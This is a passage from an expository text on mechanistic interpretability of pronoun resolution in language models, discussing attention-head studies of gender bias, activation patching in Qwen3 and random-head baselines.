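Swapping only the attention weights shows more specifically whether it matters where a head attends. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a left-to-right language model. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model continues with "was caring", it has treated "she" as the nurse, and if it continues with "was screaming", as the farmer.

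For each prompt they divided the probability of "was screaming" by that of "was caring". They then kept "she" in the text but gave one head the attention weights that it has when the pronoun is "he". If *y* is the original ratio and *y′* the ratio after this change, the head's indirect effect is:

$$\frac{y'}{y} - 1$$

For example, if the ratio were 0.50 before and 0.55 after, the effect would be 0.10. A positive effect means the head's response to the pronoun's gender helps shift the model towards the stereotypical reading.

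In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing ten well-chosen heads had as large an effect as changing all 144. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, a conference paper by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, reports that heads 5-8, 5-10 and 4-6 had the largest individual effects. In the nurse example, head 5-10 attends to the stereotypical candidate, 5-8 to the words just after it, and 4-6 to the other candidate. In an untrained GPT-2, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

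These results come from 87 of the 160 suitable sentences in one part of Winobias, a test set for gender bias in pronoun resolution. Vig and colleagues removed sentences where changing the pronoun had the opposite effect, then removed the quarter of the remaining sentences with the weakest effect. The average effect of replacing "she" with "he" (or the reverse) was 0.249 in the filtered set and 0.115 across all 160 sentences. The filtering makes the relevant heads easier to find, but it makes the stereotype look stronger than it is in the full set.

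The experiment shows that particular heads help carry gender associations into the interpretation of a pronoun. It doesn't measure whether they find the right antecedent, because the prompt ends at "she", before the words that determine which antecedent is right.

Vig and colleagues also repeated the test on the uncased BERT-base, changing its heads one at a time. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing head 5-4's influence on pronouns, but the results are hard to interpret. BERT doesn't generate text word by word, so there is no single obvious way to calculate the probability of "was caring". They tried six methods, which differed in the words they hid and in whether they included the classification and separator tokens, and the results varied considerably. In BERT-large, the effect looked concentrated in a few heads under one method but not under another.

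They also point out that BERT's coreference head and GPT-2's head 5-10 are both in layer 5 of 12. Their labels count from 0, since their list of influential heads includes one called 6-0, so the match is exact only if Clark and colleagues' label also counts from 0. The two networks were trained separately, so a match could suggest at most that such heads tend to develop in the middle layers.

### Patching the choice between "them" and "her"

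Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied how a recent language model chooses a pronoun after a phrase like "Mary and her sister". They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. Given the text "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model tends to continue with "them". Since people don't wave at bikes, "her" is more natural if the text has "her bike" instead of "her sister".

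They created 300 unfinished sentences of each type, matched word for word except for the second noun. They then kept only the sister-type sentences for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. "Her" is a possible continuation in either case, so the experiment measures the model's preference rather than its accuracy.

Activation patching compares the two sentences in three steps:

1. Run the model on the sister sentence and record the probability of "them".
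2. Run it on the bike sentence and save the output of every head at every word.
3. Run the sister sentence again, but replace one head's output at one word with the output saved from the bike sentence. Record the probability of "them" again.

If *P* is the original probability of "them" and *P′* the probability after patching, the result is the percentage change:

$$M = \frac{P' - P}{P} \times 100$$

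Suppose patching a head lowers the probability of "them" from 0.60 to 0.45. Then *M* is −25%, and the head's original output must have contained something that raised that probability. Later layers process the patched output as usual, so *M* includes effects that pass through other heads.

Path patching removes those indirect effects by resetting later components to their values in the original run, so that the patched output can influence the prediction only directly. A head that shows an effect under activation patching but not under path patching works through other components. Dang and colleagues also used a second pair of sentences, in which "with" replaces "and". The nouns stay the same in this pair, which helps separate the grouping of two people from the difference between a person and a bike.

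The replacements change the model's preference as expected. In a separate analysis of about 350 prompts, changing "and" to "with" reduced the plural pronoun's probability lead over the singular by 0.67. Replacing the second name with an object reduced it by 0.86.

### Four heads in Qwen3-1.7B

Path patching showed that layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the probability of "them". Within that layer, heads L23H12 and L23H13 had the strongest effects. From the last word, "at", both attend to "Mary" and "sister", and L23H12 gives "sister" more weight. In the bike sentence, L23H12 puts its weight on "Mary", the antecedent of "her". Dang and colleagues call these two heads the Pronoun Selection heads.

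They also report that the more a head favours the second noun over the first, the more the model favours the plural pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. These figures combine the sister and bike sentences, which differ in both attention and pronoun. Two separate clusters of points can produce a high correlation even with no relationship within either cluster, so correlations for the sister sentences alone would be more informative. The patching results don't depend on this correlation.

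The next experiment patched the query, key and value separately. Changing the query at "at" made no difference, but changing the key or the value at "sister" strongly reduced the probability of "them". The effect therefore depends on the information stored at the second noun, and the query at "at" serves much the same function in both sentences.

The two heads may not be independent. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each pair of heads shares one set. If the heads are numbered from 0 and neighbouring heads form the pairs, L23H12 and L23H13 share a set, and patching its keys and values changes both heads.

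Dang and colleagues then looked for earlier heads that affect the value at "sister". Several in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 do, L17H9 most strongly. From "at", L17H9 attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". In the bike sentence it attends only as far as "her", and when "with" replaces "and" it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly to "sister". Dang and colleagues suggest that L17H9 identifies which people form a group and passes this to the Pronoun Selection heads.

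The attention pattern fits that description well but doesn't fully explain the head's effect. Qwen processes text from left to right, so what L17H9 adds at "at" cannot change the vector stored earlier, at "sister". It must affect the value there when the model processes "sister" itself. The attention from "at" could influence the later query at "at", but patching that query made no difference. L17H9 evidently matters, though perhaps not through the attention for which it was named the Plurality Formation head.

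L13H6 is the head most like BERT's 5-4. In this head, "her" attends to "Mary" and "he" attends to "John". When the researchers added "them" to the end of the sentence, "them" attended to all of "Mary and her sister", with the largest weights on "and" and "sister". The researchers attribute about 25% of the probability difference to this head. They also suggest that it may play no direct role in predicting the pronoun and instead serve as a map of who is who. Both can be true because a head can affect the output through later heads.

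But the 25% doesn't show that the map is responsible. All the main findings come from patching at the last word or at the word that differs between the two sentences. In the example these are "at" and "sister", neither of which is a pronoun. The word "her" comes before "sister", so L13H6's output at "her" is identical in the sister and bike sentences, and patching it there would change nothing. Testing the map would require swapping the head's output at a pronoun that has different antecedents in two sentences.

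Heads with similar attention patterns also appeared in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and in GPT2-medium. The original heads behaved similarly in sentences beginning "Yesterday, John saw", though Dang and colleagues compared only attention patterns for this wording. They caution that the heads may not be unique to coreference. They also didn't investigate the feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer, although changing it in a late layer strongly affected the probability of "them".

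### Random heads and redundancy

Evidence that certain heads affect the output is stronger if altering other heads in the same way has less effect. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this for four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four to attend only to "bed" and checked whether the model still preferred "blooming" to "made". On their scale, 1 means that the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were. The average over their sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. When they altered random sets of four other heads instead, the random sets had the larger effect on this measure in 12.3% of simulations, which is above their 5% threshold. On a second measure, which covers the probabilities of all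 possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which is below it.

Without the random sets, a fall from 0.94 to 0.72 would have looked like clear evidence that subject-verb heads have a special role. The study used 48 sentences and did not test coreference, but the same problem arises for coreference heads, because altering any head can disrupt later layers and may therefore lower accuracy.

Dang and colleagues patched every head in a model, which provides a comparison of this kind because it also measures the effects of all the other heads. But Qwen3-1.7B has 448 heads, so luck can inflate the strongest effects, as it can the highest of BERT's 144 scores. The check with a different wording did not include patching, which could have corrected for this.

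Conversely, redundancy can make a head look unimportant because other heads carry the same information. Timkey and Linzen offer this as one explanation for their result. Another is that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training, when they were important.

Several mechanisms for choosing a pronoun seem to coexist in recent models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used short texts that refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", after which the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It will choose "they" if it tracks which pronoun belongs to whom, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it relies on stereotypes about technicians.

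The researchers looked for these three mechanisms inside the models. Their method learns to select part of a layer's vectors, then swaps that part between two texts and checks whether the answer changes as the mechanism predicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best swaps produced the predicted answer 78% of the time for both remembering and repeating, and 74% for stereotypes. No single mechanism accounted for the models' behaviour, but all three combined predicted 91% to 99.5% of their choices.

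The separation is less clear in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5 7B, all three mechanisms scored at least 82% on each of three test sets, although each set was meant to isolate one of them. Across models, remembering and stereotypes tended to succeed and fail on the same sets, while repeating followed a different pattern. Consistent with this, an analysis of attention heads found that remembering and stereotypes share a route that runs through a few heads and copies an occupation together with its pronoun. Repeating uses a different route, which is spread over many heads and copies the pronoun as a word.

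This affects what removing a head can reveal. If the technician and the customer are both "he", all three mechanisms give the same answer, so a model could lose its record of who is who without making a mistake. The loss would show only in texts where the mechanisms disagree.

An experiment on head 5-4 could take all of this into account with little computation. BERT-base has only 143 other heads, so a researcher could flatten each one in turn, rather than a random sample, and see where 5-4 ranks. The test sentences would hide a pronoun whose antecedent is neither the nearest person nor the stereotypical one. If flattening 5-4 alone had no effect, the researcher could flatten it together with the next-best coreference heads and compare the result with random groups of the same size. A large loss from the coreference group, but not from the random groups, would suggest that the coreference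 heads are redundant with one another.
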